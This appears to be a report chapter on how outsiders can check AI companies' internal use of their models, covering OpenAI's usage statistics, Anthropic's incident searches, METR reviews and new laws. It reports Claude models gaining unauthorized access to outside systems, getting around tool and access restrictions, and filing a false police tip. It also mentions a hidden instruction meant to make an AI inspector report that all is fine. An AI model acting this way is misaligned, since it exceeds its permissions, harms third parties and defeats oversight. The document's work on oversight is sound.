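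Monitoring civilian data centres also threatens privacy, because their records contain medical files, legal advice and private conversations. A program that reads a random sample of these records is searching the files of people who are not suspected of anything, even if no human sees the text. A government could also add political activity to the list of forbidden uses. Allowing only searches about a named decision, with a judge's approval, would reduce both dangers, but inspectors would lose the chance to discover violations that nobody had suspected.

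The AI inspector could also make mistakes or be tricked. For example, a request might contain hidden instructions to report that everything is fine. Like a vendor's classifiers, the inspector may also be unable to tell what a harmless-looking request is for.

An organization could avoid the search by buying a server and running an openly released model in its own building. Inspectors could respond by extending their monitoring to every office with a few AI chips, but they would then be watching hospitals, universities and small businesses to catch a handful of offenders.

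## Checking how AI companies use their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models use them for their own work, often before anyone else can. This is called *internal deployment*. Inspectors could find it without searching offices for a few hidden chips, because only a handful of companies matter and several publish reports on it. But outsiders have little independent evidence of how much the models contribute to this work, or of how quickly staff would notice if one misbehaved.

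### Why unreleased models matter to outsiders

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, Model 1 and the more capable Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were heavily using Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

When a company releases a model, customers and outside researchers start finding its faults, but only the company's own staff can look for faults in a model it uses only internally. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and training data, so a fault in it could carry over into the next model. And if AI greatly speeds up research, governments will have less time to respond to each new model than they had in the past.

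Calder's patient cannot even establish that a program ran. AI companies readily admit access and use, so the harder questions are about influence and human review, along with the details that would help answer them:

| What an outsider would want to know | What the public can see | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| Which unreleased models staff use | Whatever the company chooses to name | Employees, and evaluators the company lets in |
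| What the models may do, such as change code or use passwords | General descriptions | Security staff, and evaluators with similar access |
| How much of the research they do | The company's own statistics | The company's analysts, and sometimes evaluators |
| How the company monitors them | Published risk reports, with parts removed | Reviewers who read the full version |
| What has gone wrong | The company's accounts, and complaints from anyone affected | Affected organizations, and regulators for the most serious cases |

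### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has published unusually detailed statistics on internal use. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released on November 18, 2026, reports on the company's *agents*, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. In October the agents completed, without any help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

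*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000.

An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company calculated success rates up to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier can judge only 600 of 1,000 tasks and counts 276 of them as successes, or 46%. The true success rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 28%, if the agents failed at the other 400,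 to about 68%, if they succeeded at all of them. OpenAI would have to publish the share of tasks it excluded for readers to know how far off its rates could be.

The 46% completion rate may also overstate the share of the research that agents could do, because researchers choose what to delegate and presumably keep some work they expect an agent to fail at. But if researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents get better, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve.

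OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a single agent left running for 24 hours adds three to the total whether or not it produces anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mistakenly described the figure as more than three days of research output.

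OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents wrote. This finding is only weak support for the claim, because important decisions can be short. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code and one sentence advising a team to drop a project, and the sentence could matter more. Data on how often researchers received such advice and how often they rejected it would be more useful.

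Outsiders cannot check any of these numbers. OpenAI has reasons both to impress investors and to avoid alarming regulators, so it is hard to guess whether it might overstate or understate them. It did publish a 75% failure rate, which suggests that it did not select only flattering results. The figures are strong evidence that agents do a good deal of OpenAI's research work, but weaker evidence of how much they speed it up. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures, because the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

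The September report also shows how little an outside sensor would reveal. On August 7 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so someone reading the data centre's power meters would probably have missed a large shift in which models OpenAI was using.

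### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic has published several accounts of its models misbehaving. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

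Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. An outside review can evidently expose a problem before the reviewers read anything, because the company has to gather its records for them.

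Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this step flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is some evidence that the search works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, but one that caught 80% would do so 41% of the time. So the search probably doesn't miss half of such incidents, but it could still miss a fifth. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents. And because Claude is reviewing Claude's behaviour, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model it reviews.

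Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said that the impact was minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

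Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But Fortune gave more detail on one case, reporting that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the case "unacceptable".

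The January incident took about seven months to detect. When detection is this slow, a company's statement that it knows of no incidents in the past three months is weak evidence that none occurred.

Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic has published. The owner of an affected website can look for Claude's visit in its own server logs and dispute the claim that the impact was minimal. Anthropic also released a transcript from one of the hacking incidents, so other researchers can study what the model did, although they have to trust that the transcript is authentic and complete. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it searched 481 million transcripts or that it disclosed everything it found.

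### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's work for Anthropic is the best public test of what a third party can learn when a company cooperates. On October 20, three METR staff members published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment* (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). They say they relied only on the internal version of the company's August risk report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

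Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. METR had more evidence a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic had shared other non-public material as well as the drafts.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment staff know about should do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that if a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and security measures would probably prevent the worst outcomes. Some of these measures block actions in advance, for instance by confining a model to an isolated environment, while others involve reviewing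 records afterwards.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. However, METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. A more capable model would therefore weaken the main reason for the conclusion, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

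The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR disclosed that the examples were unfavourable but not what happened in them, so its readers cannot judge how serious they were. This is still probably the most valuable finding in the review. Anyone who had read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding although it could have blocked it.

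According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the public version also disclosed an unflattering case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

METR was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose reviewers who see only a company's own document would agree with a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher (both figures are invented). Their agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is little support on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale. Reviewers who could read the logs would be less likely to agree with a false rating, so their agreement would be stronger evidence.

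### From reading reports to working inside

METR has since gained much closer access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Six METR staff began receiving this access in October, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

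The first results appeared on November 5. One question was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to be dangerous. Anthropic expects that risks from automated research may begin when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August it judged that it had not reached this point, but admitted to being less confident in that judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

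More access did not settle the matter because the threshold concerns AI's influence, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, just as nobody can observe what Calder's doctor would have decided without the program. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain.

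Readers also could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed this evidence, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows how much of the conclusion rests on trust in METR, but it does not let readers check the conclusion themselves.

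Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors. METR also has less power than bank supervisors, because they have legal powers and METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission.

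METR's record partly answers the concern that companies can capture their reviewers. Besides criticizing the monitoring, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the text. A captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. But this record can't make up for a lack of staff, since six people can read only a tiny part of the hundreds of millions of transcripts a company holds.

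METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that agents inside AI companies could start operating outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study. They took part voluntarily, so a company with worse problems could have declined.

### What the law requires

Laws in three American states and the European Union now partly cover companies' internal use of AI. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

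These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the most direct legal duty on the subject, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. California's public records law does not give anyone else a right to see either document.

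SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most other reportable incidents involve death or injury. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify, so the public would not learn about such cases through this requirement.

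The law does make voluntary statements more valuable. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them as far as it can without exposing that information. It must also keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator could compare it with the published text.

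New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a news site about payments, reported in November 2026 that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The state has already opened registration, which will give it a list of the companies the law covers.

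Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not begin until 2028. In its first close look at Anthropic in October 2026, METR found that the company's main internal model had changed within months, so the models that Illinois's auditors examine may be several generations newer than any discussed here.

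The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to assess serious risks, including loss of human control, throughout a model's life and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. They give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model by the time they put it on the European market. If staff have already been using the model for six months by then, the report may come six months too late to check internal use.

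The AI Act is unclear about models that never reach the market. One of its recitals, which guide how courts interpret the Act, suggests that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that don't affect people's rights or the provision of a product or service. It also says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn that a powerful model exists before the public does.

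### The American framework for access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

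In early November, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the government tests a model or what it would do with a worrying result. If a company advertises that the government saw its model before release, the public should treat this as evidence that the government had access to the model, not that it checked the model carefully.

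The framework also suits internal deployment poorly because its timing depends on the release date. If staff use a model for a year before release, the government might not receive it until the twelfth month. The government might never receive a model that the company doesn't release.

### What each kind of check could establish

Suppose a company claims that an engineer reviews every change an agent makes to the code that trains its next model. Four arrangements could help test the claim:

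| Arrangement | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | That the company admits a practice or a failure | The company chooses what to measure and what to leave out |
| Confidential reporting to a regulator | That the company made a specific claim on a certain date and could be penalized for lying | The regulator may have only the company's account, and the public sees little |
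| Independent audit | Whether records from a sample of changes match the claim | Auditors see a limited period and need a standard to audit against |
| Resident inspectors | How engineers review changes in practice, and incidents soon after they happen | They may grow close to the staff, and without a legal right of access the company can remove them |

Self-reports can establish who has access to a company's models and how they use them, but they are weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. A regulator that receives confidential reports from several companies can notice if one reports no incidents while its competitors report ten a year, but it can't tell whether that company is safer or just looks for incidents less carefully.

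An auditor could pick 300 changes at random and check who approved each one, how long the approver had it open, and how often approvers sent changes back. This would be good evidence of whether engineers had the time and authority to reject changes, but not of whether they thought carefully about them.

However, Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. An auditor can check a rule that every change needs a second engineer's approval, but has no settled method for checking that a model is not misaligned. Cotra's objection therefore applies much more strongly to audits of overall risk than to audits of monitoring and review, though even the latter would establish little if the law let companies write vague frameworks.

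Resident inspectors could learn the most. They could see which permissions a model actually has, compare an incident report with the logs behind it, and ask an engineer why an alert went unanswered. They would also be there when a company began using a new model. Scher and Thiergart argue that, for treaties, greater access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the model they tested was the one staff were using, for instance by comparing hashes of the weights.

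Companies have good reasons to resist some of this. A description of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help an intruder, and giving inspectors the same access as employees creates more accounts for a spy to steal. A research method that makes training much cheaper is a valuable secret, and publishing it could also make AI more dangerous by helping less careful developers catch up. OpenAI accepts that companies should have to track publicly how far AI is automating their research, but says it must balance transparency against security and proprietary information.

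As with Calder's trade secrets, these are better reasons for keeping technical details from the public than from a few vetted inspectors bound to secrecy. A legal duty on every large developer would also reduce the commercial cost, since no company would have to reveal more than its competitors.

Some useful facts are barely sensitive. A company could publish the share of agent sessions it monitors, the number of incidents it finds each quarter and the median time it takes to find them, without telling competitors how to train a better model.
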